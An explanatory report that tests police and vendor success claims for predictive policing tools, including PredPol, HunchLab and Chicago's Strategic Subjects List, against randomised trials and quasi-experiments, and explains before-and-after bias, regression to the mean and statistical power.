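# Independent trials and deployers' success claims for algorithmic tools in policing, migration and welfare

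## What a trial measures that a success claim does not

Police forces, migration authorities and welfare agencies use algorithmic tools to help decide where to patrol, where to house refugees, which families to visit and which benefit claims to check. The tools compute a score, ranking, map or alert from data, often records that the agency already holds. An officer or caseworker then usually makes the final decision. Agencies and their suppliers often announce that these tools work, and they usually cite a figure to support the success claim. Judging that figure requires knowing what would have happened without the tool.

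PredPol, a California company that sold crime-forecasting software, reported in a press release that car burglaries in the city of Alhambra fell by 21% and car thefts by 8% after the police began using its product. Those figures compare the city with its own past. RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised evaluation of a crime-forecasting tool in Shreveport, Louisiana, comparing areas that used the tool with similar areas that did not over the same period. RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime where the tool was used, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Shreveport's police had built their own model, so this result does not refute PredPol's numbers.

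### Who reports, and what they gain

The developer is the company or research team that builds a tool, and good results help it sell the tool or fund more work. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool on real cases, and good results justify the money and staff time it has spent. An independent evaluator has no part in building, selling or using the tool, and is free to publish any result.

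Commercial contracts can tie the developer's interest to the deployer's. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013), drawing on an investigation by SF Weekly, describes the contract under which Alhambra bought PredPol's software for $27,500. The city had to provide testimonials on request, refer the company to other agencies, host visitors and take part in joint press conferences. Alhambra's police chief was also the source of the 21% burglary figure. The count may still be correct, but the city and the company probably would not have publicized an increase.

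Evaluators also have a stake in the results, and some are more independent than others. Braga, Papachristos and Hureau reviewed the research on hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on small high-crime places. They disclosed that Braga had helped run three earlier evaluations that found the practice effective, and that he might be uncomfortable reporting findings that contradicted his own.

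The company that develops a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often deploys it too. Much of what the company publishes about its models after release is post-deployment evaluation, which assesses a system while people are using it.

### Six kinds of figure

An effect is the difference between what happened with the tool and what would have happened without it. If Y(1) is the number of burglaries in one district in one year with the tool, and Y(0) is the number without it, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers for the same district and year, so every study of effects has to estimate the missing one. Success claims usually either leave it out or assume its value.

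Accurate predictions do not show that a tool improves outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool with perfect predictions may change nothing if staff ignore it, while a weak one could help by making decisions more consistent. Accuracy is also hard to measure on real cases. Defendants kept in jail cannot miss a court date, so developers can check forecasts of missed court dates only on people whom judges released. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) uses a mathematical model to show that the measurement that best predicts an outcome is almost never the best one for choosing what to do about it. For instance, a school might predict dropout very well from past grades and still not know whether a pupil needs tutoring or somewhere quiet to live.

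Many success claims count outputs, the things a tool or its users produce, such as alerts, arrests, flags and minutes saved. Outcomes are the things the tool is meant to change, such as crime, injuries to children or employment. A tool can produce many outputs without changing outcomes. Liu and colleagues cite a hospital warning system that raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Arrest counts also depend on where commanders send officers, and officers might have caught some of the same people without the tool.

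User surveys record what staff think of a tool. Caseworkers may well be right that it helps, but they have not handled the same cases without it, and colleagues who stopped using it may not answer the survey.

A backtest uses past data to simulate what a tool would have achieved. The developer has to predict the results of decisions that nobody made, and usually assumes that staff will follow the tool's advice and that the future will resemble the training data.

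Agencies estimate savings by multiplying a tool's output by an assumed value. Suppose an agency uses a tool to flag 1,000 benefit claims, values each at £500 and announces savings of £500,000. If its old checks would have stopped 700 of those claims, and another 100 were legitimate, the tool saved £100,000 on the remaining 200, before subtracting the cost of the software. Press releases rarely give the numbers needed for this calculation.

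### Before and after

The most common claim in policing is a before-and-after change. Suppose two similar districts each had 100 burglaries last year. This year, one uses a tool that maps where to patrol and records 88 burglaries, while the other carries on as usual and records 90. The police can truthfully announce a 12% fall in the first district, but burglaries fell by 10% in the second without the tool. The comparison therefore supports an effect of about 2%, or 88 burglaries instead of the expected 90. The rest of the fall has some other cause, perhaps the weather, better locks or a general decline in crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly warns that a drop in a hot spot could just reflect larger declines across the jurisdiction.

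A success claim can also understate a tool's effect. If burglaries in the second district had risen to 110, the 12% fall would have hidden a 20% reduction. With the original counts, the districts differ by only two burglaries. A count near 90 typically differs from its long-run average by nine or ten through chance alone (roughly the square root of the count), so this pair of districts can't really establish even the 2% reduction.

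When burglary falls by 10% in a place where nobody intervened, the reason is often that the year before was unusually bad. Each year's count depends partly on the area's underlying rate and partly on luck, and the luck tends not to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If m is the long-run average, x the latest count and r the share of the excess that usually persists, the expected count next year is m + r(x − m). A district that averages 80 burglaries, has just had 100 and keeps half of the excess should expect 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 90. Agencies tend to introduce tools where crime has just peaked, so part of the fall they later report would have happened without the tool.

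A very large part of a reported fall in crime can come from choosing places where crime was recently high. In New York, an algorithm helps to select small zones where the police department deploys large numbers of officers on foot. The department credited this deployment with a 62.5% fall in shootings inside the zones from January to April 2026. Vital City, a New York policy magazine, simulated the selection step alone. For each summer since 2010, it ranked the city's blocks by recent crime, took the worst until they covered 12 square miles, and compared those blocks with the previous summer. Between 2015 and 2023, when by the magazine's account no zone programme was running, shootings in blocks picked on the prior year's count fell by 76% on average, while shootings across the city rose by an average of 6% a year. Even in the summer of 2020, when shootings across the city rose by 150%, shootings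 in the blocks picked on 2019 figures fell by 47%.

The simulation probably overstates the problem for the real zones. The police have not published their selection method, and a real zone covers about 24 blocks, so luck partly averages out. The magazine also accepts that hot spots policing works in many contexts, but argues that a before-and-after figure can't show whether it worked in this deployment.

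New York's police department usually reported that crime fell by 20% to 44% in the zones it patrolled under an earlier programme, Operation Impact. In 2016, the researchers John MacDonald, Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller compared those zones with similar blocks in the same precincts and estimated that the patrols had reduced crime by 10% to 14%, according to Vital City.

### Randomised trials and their substitutes

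In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases, days or districts get the tool. A district with a recent bad year, a new shopping centre or an energetic police chief is as likely to land in one group as in the other. On average, the groups differ only in whether they get the tool, so the comparison group's outcomes provide the estimate of Y(0). The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) notes that randomisation is unusually practical with software, because an agency can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who receives training and encouragement to use it.

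Trials also have weaknesses. Random assignment reliably balances the groups only when there are many units, and a police force may have only a handful of districts. If burglars move from patrolled streets to unpatrolled ones, burglary rises in the comparison group and the tool looks more effective than it is. A trial's report also needs to state what the tool was compared with, because a comparison with hand-drawn crime maps measures something different from a comparison with ordinary patrols.

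When an agency cannot or will not randomise, researchers use quasi-experiments. These estimate an effect by finding or constructing a credible comparison group or, in some designs, by projecting the earlier trend forward.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after the launch. The analyst fits the trend in, say, 36 months of burglary counts, extends it past the launch date, and treats the gap between that line and the actual counts as the effect. This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Liu and colleagues describe a study of Kentucky, where a law of June 2011 required judges to take more account of a risk score when setting bail, and release without a cash bond jumped. But the law also required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash unless they justified doing otherwise, so the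 jump may be due as much to that requirement as to the score.

The burglary example uses a method called difference-in-differences. The analyst takes the change in the district with the tool and subtracts the change in the district without it: (88 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −2. The districts can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool both would have changed by the same amount. Analysts check whether the districts moved in parallel in earlier years, though this does not guarantee that they would have continued to do so. If the agency chose its district because burglary had just spiked there, and the comparison district had no spike, the assumption fails and regression to the mean can be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

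Synthetic control helps when no single district is similar enough to the treated one. The analyst takes a weighted average of several untreated districts, perhaps 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. The weights are chosen so that the mixture closely tracks the treated district for years before the launch, and the mixture then stands in for Y(0). This works only if the mixture would have kept tracking the district without the tool, and if the tool did not also affect the districts in the mixture. Liu and colleagues regard difference-in-differences and synthetic control as particularly vulnerable to failures of such assumptions, since both are usually used without randomisation.

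### Reading a trial's result

Staff do not always use the tools they are given. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Trials therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to the tool whether or not anyone followed its advice. If following the advice raises employment by 10 percentage points and assignment leads half of the caseworkers to follow it, the intention-to-treat effect is 5 points, which is the figure an agency mostly needs when deciding whether to buy the software. Comparing only the caseworkers who followed the advice with everyone else would undo the randomisation, because willing caseworkers may differ from reluctant ones in other ways.

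In a pre-analysis plan, researchers publicly record which outcomes they will analyse, and how, before anyone sees the results. Without one, a team can measure twenty unrelated outcomes and publish the best. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a useless tool then has a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Success claims rarely come with such a plan. Techdirt found that crime in Santa Cruz, an early PredPol customer, rose by 20% in 2012 and then fell sharply in 2013, so the verdict on the software depended on which year was chosen.

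Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If burglaries occur independently, detecting a 12% fall with that power takes roughly 1,000 burglaries in each group. Detecting a 2% fall takes about 39,000 in each group, or about 390 districts like those in the example, and few police trials could come near that size.

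A trial can find "no significant effect" even when a tool has an effect. Suppose a trial estimates a 5% fall in burglary, with a 95% confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 7% rise. This result is not significant, but it is compatible with both no effect and the 12% fall that the police announced. An interval from a 1% fall to a 1% rise would be good evidence that the tool does very little. Readers therefore need to see the interval for a null result like Shreveport's before concluding that the tool failed.

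Who evaluated a tool and how strong the study design was are separate questions, though people often confuse them. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested a placement tool that members of the research team had built, so the design was strong but the evaluators had a stake in the result. Techdirt had no stake in PredPol, but much of its case against the company rests on year-to-year crime counts with no comparison area, the same kind of evidence it faults PredPol for using. To test fairly whether independent evaluators find smaller effects than developers do, researchers have to compare studies of similar design.

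## Crime maps: before-and-after figures against randomised trials

Chicago's police used an algorithm to rank people by risk, but most crime-forecasting software ranks places. It relies on the fact that some blocks have many burglaries year after year, and that the risk nearby is higher than usual for a while after any burglary because burglars tend to return to streets they know.

PredPol's founders modelled both with a method that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS). In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues describe the version that police tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The software cuts a police division into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block, and gives box n an expected crime rate at time t:

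λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. The background rate μₙ is high where the past year's count is high. Each crime also temporarily raises the risk. θ is the average number of further crimes it sets off, and ω is how fast the added risk fades. In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. The day after a burglary, the expected rate is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.028, nearly three times the background. It falls to 0.020 after a week and 0.011 after a month.

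Police records don't show which burglaries were triggered by earlier ones, so the software estimates this. It guesses the parameters, computes the probability that each crime triggered each later one, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates converge. In Los Angeles it did this at 4 a.m. every day, using the last 365 days of crime reports, and put the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map. Commanders printed the map for roll call and told officers to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

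Such a map can reduce crime only if the boxes are better places to patrol than those officers would have patrolled anyway, officers go there, and their presence deters offenders rather than just moving them nearby. Researchers have tested different conditions against different alternatives, so police in one city often can't use another city's result to answer their own question.

### What the early figures compared

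PredPol's best-known early figure comes from Foothill, a division of the Los Angeles police. In August 2012 the trade outlet Police Oracle credited the software with a 12% drop in crime there and a 27% drop in Santa Cruz, in an article that BarkGrowlBite reposted as *Yet Another Computer Crime Fighting Tool* (2012). PredPol advertised year-on-year falls of 12% to 25% in burglaries and car thefts across the two cities. Foothill's captain, Sean Malinowski, told LAist that burglary had fallen by 25% during a six-month trial. Techdirt pointed out that the 13% fall in PredPol's own chart for Foothill came to about one crime a day.

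Santa Cruz's result again depended on the baseline. According to the City of Santa Cruz's *Predictive Policing*, burglaries in the first six months with the software were 11% lower than in the first half of 2011, but only 4% lower than in the same six months of 2010. The 4% figure is better because it at least compares the same time of year.

Foothill's police were also doing a lot besides following maps. LAPD's *A Day without Crime* credited PredPol alongside Palantir's analysis software, the California Highway Patrol, a valley-wide crime task force, local clergy and several community groups.

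Atlanta's figures were better evidence because they came with a comparison group. For 90 days from July 2013, police in two of the city's six zones used PredPol against burglary, car theft and robbery. Police Chief Magazine's *Predictive Policing in Action in Atlanta, Georgia* reported that total crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones compared with the previous 90 days, while it rose by 1% to 8% in the other four. *Atlanta police chief highlights innovative use of PredPol’s predictive policing* (2014) identifies the article's authors as the city's police chief and two co-founders of PredPol. Despite its headline, PredPol's blog post *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014) reported falls of 7% and 9% for the same pilot, with crime in the other four zones flat or up by 4% to 9%.

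Neither account mentions randomisation, and zones picked after a bad spring would probably have improved anyway. Even if the two zones had been chosen at random, the results would be only weak evidence of an effect, because the probability of picking the two zones with the best results by chance would have been 1 in 15. The department extended PredPol to the whole city that November, which ended the comparison. It stopped using the software in 2016, according to emails in MuckRock's *Effectiveness of PredPol predictive policing systems (Atlanta Police Department)*.

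The Los Angeles police department's inspector general reviewed the programme in 2019 and concluded that the department's data were inadequate for measuring the programme's effect on crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. This is odd, because the department had taken part in a large randomised trial of the software at the start.

### Los Angeles and Kent: software against analysts

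The trial ran in Foothill from November 2011 until late April 2012, roughly the six months covered by the 12% claim. It later moved to the North Hollywood and Southwest divisions and ended in January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the software independently drew a map of 20 boxes per shift. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues randomised the maps on 510 days.

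In Foothill, the software drew the map on 62 days and an analyst drew it on another 62. Police recorded 346 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on software days and 347 on analyst days. Whatever lowered crime in Foothill that winter seems to have worked just as well when the analyst drew the map. Across all three divisions, the published counts work out to about 1% fewer crimes per day on software days. Random variation in counts of that size gives a 95% interval from roughly 7% fewer to 5% more.

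This comparison could hide some of the software's benefit if patrols on the software's days also deterred burglars on the analyst's days. The researchers considered this and cited evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours, so it is probably a small problem.

The trial is best known for a different number, a 7.4% reduction in crime "as a function of patrol time". Officers logged the minutes they spent in the boxes, and the researchers fitted a straight line relating each day's crime in a division to those minutes. On software days, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average patrol time, about 31 minutes per box per day, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58, or 7.4%. The standard error implies an interval from about 1% to 14%.

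The 7.4% figure compares patrolled boxes with a hypothetical division whose officers never enter them, so it doesn't compare the software with analysts. On analyst days the line also sloped downwards, at a little under half the rate, but that slope was not statistically significant. Concluding that the software worked and the analysts didn't would require a test of the difference between the slopes, which the researchers did not report. The slopes differ by 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a margin of error of about 1.3 based on the published standard errors.

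A more basic problem is that the trial randomised which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time, and calls for help left them with less of it. A day with a lot of crime therefore tends to have fewer patrol minutes even if the patrols deter nobody, and this alone would make the line slope downwards.

The counts inside the boxes are also hard to reconcile with a 7.4% fall. In Southwest, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the division's crime on days when officers did not have its map, and 3.9% on days when they did. Patrols thus removed less than one percentage point of the division's crime from the boxes, and most of a 7.4% reduction would have had to come from outside them. The researchers argue that deterrence spreads, since an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for hours, but this spillover would have to be several times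 larger than the direct effect.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's clearinghouse for programme evaluations, rates the ETAS programme "Promising" and describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with analysts' patrols. The trial doesn't support that comparison. The researchers' projected savings could be misread in a similar way. They estimated that ETAS patrols would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year compared with no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, patrols based on the analysts' maps would save $8.2 million, which a city that already employs analysts would have to subtract from the $17.3 million.

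The trial did show that the software forecast crime better than the analysts. In Southwest, it captured 4.7% of crimes on days when officers did not have its map, against 2.1% for the analyst under the same conditions. In Kent, the software and a police analyst each chose boxes in two districts for 58 days in early 2013. The software captured 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone, against 6.8% for the analyst, and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, against 4.0%. No officer saw either set of boxes, so no patrols followed the forecasts and the Kent result can't support any claim about crime reduction.

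It is less clear why the software won. The Los Angeles analysts mostly picked places where crimes had occurred in the last few days. Only 27% of the Southwest analyst's boxes reappeared the next day and 3% a month later, compared with 97% and 62% of the software's. The software kept sending officers to much the same blocks, despite the talk of fast-moving hot spots. A simple count of the past year's burglaries might have produced a good part of the gain. The researchers compared their model's results in the trial with maps of the last three and seven days, but not with a map of the last year. They do cite earlier tests on historical data in which models of this type beat maps of long-term hot spots.

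Five of the seven researchers disclosed ties to PredPol. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded it, and three others sat on its advisory board. The other two researchers worked for the police forces in the trial. One was Malinowski, the captain who had announced the 25% fall in burglary. The trial's design was still strong, and the team published the counts that make it possible to question its headline result.

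### Shreveport and Montevideo: the same contest elsewhere

RAND's Shreveport evaluation also compared forecasts with an existing way of choosing places, but in that trial the police randomised whole districts. They grouped six districts by crime level, then split each group at random between treatment and control. The police department's own model estimated the probability of at least one property crime in each block-sized cell over the coming month. From June to December 2012, the three treatment districts sent officers on overtime to cells with a probability of 40% or more. The three control districts also ran overtime operations, but in places where property crimes had recently clustered.

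Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with the forecasts and 24 without. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54. The forecast districts had averaged 357 crimes the year before, so the estimated effect is a 4% fall, with a 95% interval from a fall of about a third to a rise of a quarter. That interval is far too wide to tell whether the forecasts reduced crime. RAND calculated that the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if crime fell by at least 30%.

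The districts also did not carry out the plan as designed. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree what officers should do in the forecast cells, but those meetings never happened. Overtime hours fell from about 1,200 a month at the start to about 400 from September on. The forecasts barely changed from month to month, and RAND's staff heard officers say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were.

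In Shreveport, one command ran two of the three forecast districts, with a dedicated sergeant and hand-picked officers. In the first four months, property crime in that command's districts was 35% lower relative to their matched control districts, a statistically significant difference. A department that wanted to claim success could have stopped in September and truthfully announced that figure. In November, crime was about 20% higher than a year earlier in the forecast districts and 22% lower in the control districts. RAND warned against treating the early reduction as an effect of the programme, because it had run many tests on the same data and the two groups had diverged by as much in earlier years.

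In Montevideo, Uruguay's capital, the police compared PredPol with their own analysts in a trial that randomly assigned about half of the precincts to each. According to CAF's *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015), a presentation on the city's patrol strategy, the software issued ten new boxes per precinct for every eight-hour shift, while the analysts updated their heat maps once a month. Robbery followed a similar course in both groups, and the evaluators found no statistically significant difference in crime. They judged the local analysts more cost-effective. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations in the crime rate, so it could have missed a small advantage for PredPol.

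The time officers spend in target areas may matter more than who chooses those areas. Police in Montevideo struggled to deliver the planned patrol hours, but crime fell significantly when they met their targets, according to CAF's presentation. In a separate experiment in one precinct, a specially trained squad patrolled target areas chosen at random for each shift. The squad spent 20% more time at its assigned sites than ordinary officers did, and robberies were 30% lower, though only in shifts when crime was usually high.

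### Philadelphia: software and a patrol car against usual policing

Testing whether patrolling forecast areas works better than ordinary policing requires a control group that gets no forecasts. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reported such a trial. The trial used HunchLab, a program by the local company Azavea that combined crime history with features such as income, vacant housing and distance to schools and bus stops. For each eight-hour shift, HunchLab marked three squares per police district, each 500 feet across.

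The researchers assigned 20 districts at random to four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the squares at roll call and visited when they could. In another, officers in a marked car did little except patrol the squares. In the third, plain-clothes officers used an unmarked car. In the control group, officers had no access to the software and policed as usual. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and, after a new random assignment, violent crime for three months the following winter.

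In the marked-car districts, property crime in and immediately around the squares was 31% lower than in the control districts, with a 95% interval from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. The paper gives a p-value of 0.208, but a conventional two-sided test on the published estimate would give about 0.43. Property crime was slightly higher in the roll-call awareness and unmarked-car districts than in the control districts, and violent crime was higher in all three patrol groups. None of these increases was close to statistical significance either.

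Ratcliffe and colleagues nonetheless wrote of "substantial benefits" from marked cars in their abstract, but later called the evidence modest. None of them had a financial stake in the software, though several worked for the police department. Even if the benefit were real, it would be small in absolute terms. In the five control districts, the areas that patrols would have covered had 68 property crimes over the three months. A 31% reduction would have prevented about 21 of them and required about 450 eight-hour car shifts. Property crime was also lower in the eight hours after the patrols, which would add to the benefit, but that result was not statistically significant either.

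Even a clear success would not have shown whether the software or the dedicated car caused it, because the marked-car districts had both and the control districts had neither. The car might have done equally well on blocks that a sergeant picked from memory. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a group with dedicated cars and hand-picked blocks. The Los Angeles trial came closer to that comparison, but it had no group without directed patrols. Neither trial's results can supply the comparison missing from the other, because the cities used different software, crime counts and patrols.

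### Can a trial in a few city blocks find anything?

Two of the Philadelphia researchers, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), later argued in *Was the pope to blame* that their trial had little chance of reaching statistical significance. They looked only at the three squares, without the surrounding blocks. Property crime occurred there on 3.3% of district-days in the control group and 1.3% in the marked-car group, which is 60% lower. With five districts in each group over 90 days, that is 15 district-days with a crime against 6. They calculated that the trial had a power of about 14%, meaning that if marked cars really did cut crime in the squares by 60%, a trial like this one would fail to reach significance about six times in seven.

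The title refers to Pope Francis, whose visit to Philadelphia in September 2015 forced a break between the two phases. But a longer trial would hardly have helped, since doubling the number of days raises statistical power only from 13.7% to 13.9%. Extra days make the estimate for each district more precise, but the trial would still compare five districts with five others, and districts differ for many reasons besides patrols. Using marked cars in 15 districts, with 5 as controls, raises power to 24%. A trial in a city the size of London, with 23 districts in each group, would have a power of 32%. Of the changes that Taylor and Ratcliffe tried one at a time, only making the patrol areas 15 times larger exceeded the usual 80% target, with a power of 85%.

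Their calculation is a good reason not to treat the Philadelphia trial as proof that the patrols failed, but it doesn't make the 31% figure credible, since a trial with so little statistical power can easily produce a difference that large by chance. The proposed remedy assumes that patrols would still cut crime by 60% across an area 15 times larger, which seems unlikely with one car. It also gives up much of what vendors were selling, which was the ability to direct officers to a single block.

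Small areas are only part of the problem. Statistical power also depends heavily on how many units are randomised, and 20 districts is very few. In Bogotá, Blattman, Green and colleagues randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services, both or neither (*Pushing Crime Around the Corner*, 2017). The streets were chosen without forecasting software. In a later version, *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (2019), they could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2% to 3%, partly because property crime had moved to nearby streets. They also found suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city. A field experiment in Pittsburgh, which sent patrols to predicted hot spots of violent crime, found statistically significant reductions from foot patrols but not from car patrols, and no sign of displacement.

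The Los Angeles trial also avoided the worst of the problem by randomising days and counting crime across whole divisions. Its counts were large enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a 9% difference between the software's days and the analysts'. The trial would probably have detected a 12% advantage over analysts, the size of the Foothill claim, but it could easily have missed an advantage of 2% or 3%, which the Shreveport and Philadelphia trials would not have detected at all.

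### Plainfield: counting correct predictions

Journalists have tested the software more directly, by counting how often its predictions came true. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* examined 23,631 predictions that the company, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each was for one type of crime in one place during one shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a later report of that type of crime. For burglary predictions, the rate was 0.1%.

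These figures undermine any suggestion that the software could predict where the next crime would be, but they are weaker evidence about whether it was useful. Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, received some 80 predictions a day, and the most crimes of any kind that police recorded in one day was 22, so most predictions had to fail however good the software was. In the Los Angeles trial, the software captured about twice as much crime as the analysts did, yet only around 1% of its boxes contained a crime during a shift. (Those boxes counted any of three property crimes, so this rate is not strictly comparable with Plainfield's.) To judge the software by its hit rate, readers would need the rate for boxes picked at random or by an experienced officer, and The Markup's article gives neither.

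A hit rate also falls when patrols deter crime, because the prediction then counts as wrong. To avoid this, The Markup excluded the 129 predicted locations that officers had visited, and found that including them made little difference.

Deterrence was hardly an issue in Plainfield, where officials said that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. Geolitica's website nevertheless quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and loved "our successes". Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year, and a police captain there told The Markup that the money could probably have gone to the department's summer mentoring programme. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which had already bought HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

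## Lists of high-risk people: accurate prediction against effects on violence

A police force that ranks people can check its forecasts by looking up who was later shot or arrested. Chicago's police did this with their Strategic Subjects List and publicised the results. They did much less to find out whether the list reduced shootings.

### What the Chicago list measured

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model with federal money. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which relied on research showing that homicide victims tend to have been arrested alongside other victims. A person had a first-degree link if police had once arrested him with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if he and the later victim had each been arrested with the same third person. The model added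 up the links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the score ever more steeply as links accumulated. For some people it produced odds of being killed that were thousands of times the general public's, probably because of the fitted curve, and the developers capped the scores at "500+".

On 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. They had an average of 19 previous arrests, and their average age at the most recent one was under 23. Each district was supposed to get the names of its 20 highest scorers and everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters staff changed the selection using their own intelligence information.

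Headquarters let district commanders decide what to do with the names. In ten of the 22 districts, officers were to make contact with listed people if they happened to notice them. In seven, officers went looking for them, usually at home, and five districts mixed the two approaches. Only one district sent its commander or a deputy, with someone from a non-profit organisation, to warn people that they were in danger. Nobody mentioned the list in 69% of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at the department's management meetings.

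Later versions dropped the links and used a person's own record, such as how often he had been shot or arrested with a weapon. They also scored far more people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, about 399,000 people in all. Police used the scores to help choose people for home visits, called custom notifications, and sometimes for tougher prosecution.

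### "On the list"

In May 2016 the Chicago police said that more than 70% of the people shot in the city so far that year were on the list, as were more than 80% of those arrested for shootings. Monica Davey reported both figures in the New York Times, along with the police superintendent's statement that some 1,400 people, all of them on the list, were responsible for much of the violence. CBS News combined these claims, telling viewers that 85% of the city's "victims or victimizers" were on a list of 1,400 people.

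That is almost certainly wrong. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 top-ranked people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. At that rate, 1,400 people would include about 400 who were involved in gun violence. Chicago had 773 homicides in 2016, and 70% of those victims would be about 540 people, not counting anyone who was shot and survived. The police figures must refer to everyone with a score, equal to about 15% of the city's population.

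A list of people with arrest records would have done about as well without any scoring. Saunders and colleagues found that 79% of Chicago's homicide victims in the year after March 2013 had an arrest record. The much shorter list that police used that year contained three of the 405 victims.

Using even an accurate short list might not prevent any shootings, and successful prevention would make the list look less accurate by lowering the share of victims who were on it. If 100 people were shot in a year and 70 of them were on the list, that share would be 70%. If police visits had prevented half of the shootings of listed people, there would have been 65 victims, 35 of them listed, and the share would have been 54%.

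The mathematician Cathy O'Neil raised another problem with the arrest figure in *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on her blog, mathbabe. If police arrest people because they are on a list, the share of arrested people who were on it is poor evidence of the list's accuracy.

### The 2013 pilot against a comparison group

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood worked at RAND, which also evaluated Shreveport's forecasts. The Chicago police department refused to randomise, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Some of them scored as high as people on the list but were left off because their districts had many high scorers or because headquarters had passed them over.

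The researchers estimated each person's probability p of being listed from his age, arrests, links and score. They then weighted each comparison person by p/(1 − p), so those who most resembled the listed people counted most. The weighted comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its average score was still lower than the listed group's (209 against 269), so the researchers also adjusted for that difference.

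Over the following year, listed people had 20% lower odds of being shot than the comparison group, but the published standard error implies a 95% interval from 63% lower to 75% higher. The interval for being murdered is even wider. *Predictions put into practice* states that listed people were "not more or less likely" to become victims, which is a stronger claim than these estimates justify. The pilot produced no measurable protection, but a study of this size could easily have missed a reduction of a third.

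Listed people had 2.88 times the odds of being arrested for a shooting compared with the matched group (confidence interval about 1.2 to 6.7). That estimate is based on the arrests of nine listed people and five people in the matched group. It was the only significant result among five outcomes. Listed people were not significantly more likely to be arrested in general, although officers recorded more contacts with them.

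The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. This could explain the extra arrests, and it might be a benefit if officers caught the right people. But headquarters also chose names using intelligence that the researchers couldn't see. If it picked people who were more dangerous than their records suggested, that alone could raise arrests for shootings among those listed and hide some protective effect. The researchers acknowledge that their method reduces this kind of bias but doesn't eliminate it.

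Homicides across the city had started to decline before the list was introduced. The researchers found a statistically significant fall of 3.9 homicides a month at its introduction, after adjusting for the season. But when they ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis with false starting dates, every month from October 2012 to March 2013 gave a larger fall, of between 4.1 and 6.3. Protecting the people on the list also could not have changed the city's total much. Saving all three who were killed would have reduced it by less than 1%, although the list could also have prevented killings committed by people on it.

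### "We are now using version 5"

The study appeared online on 12 August 2016. Five days later, the Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) called the findings "no longer relevant". The department said that RAND had studied version 1 and that version 5 was "more than 3 times as accurate".

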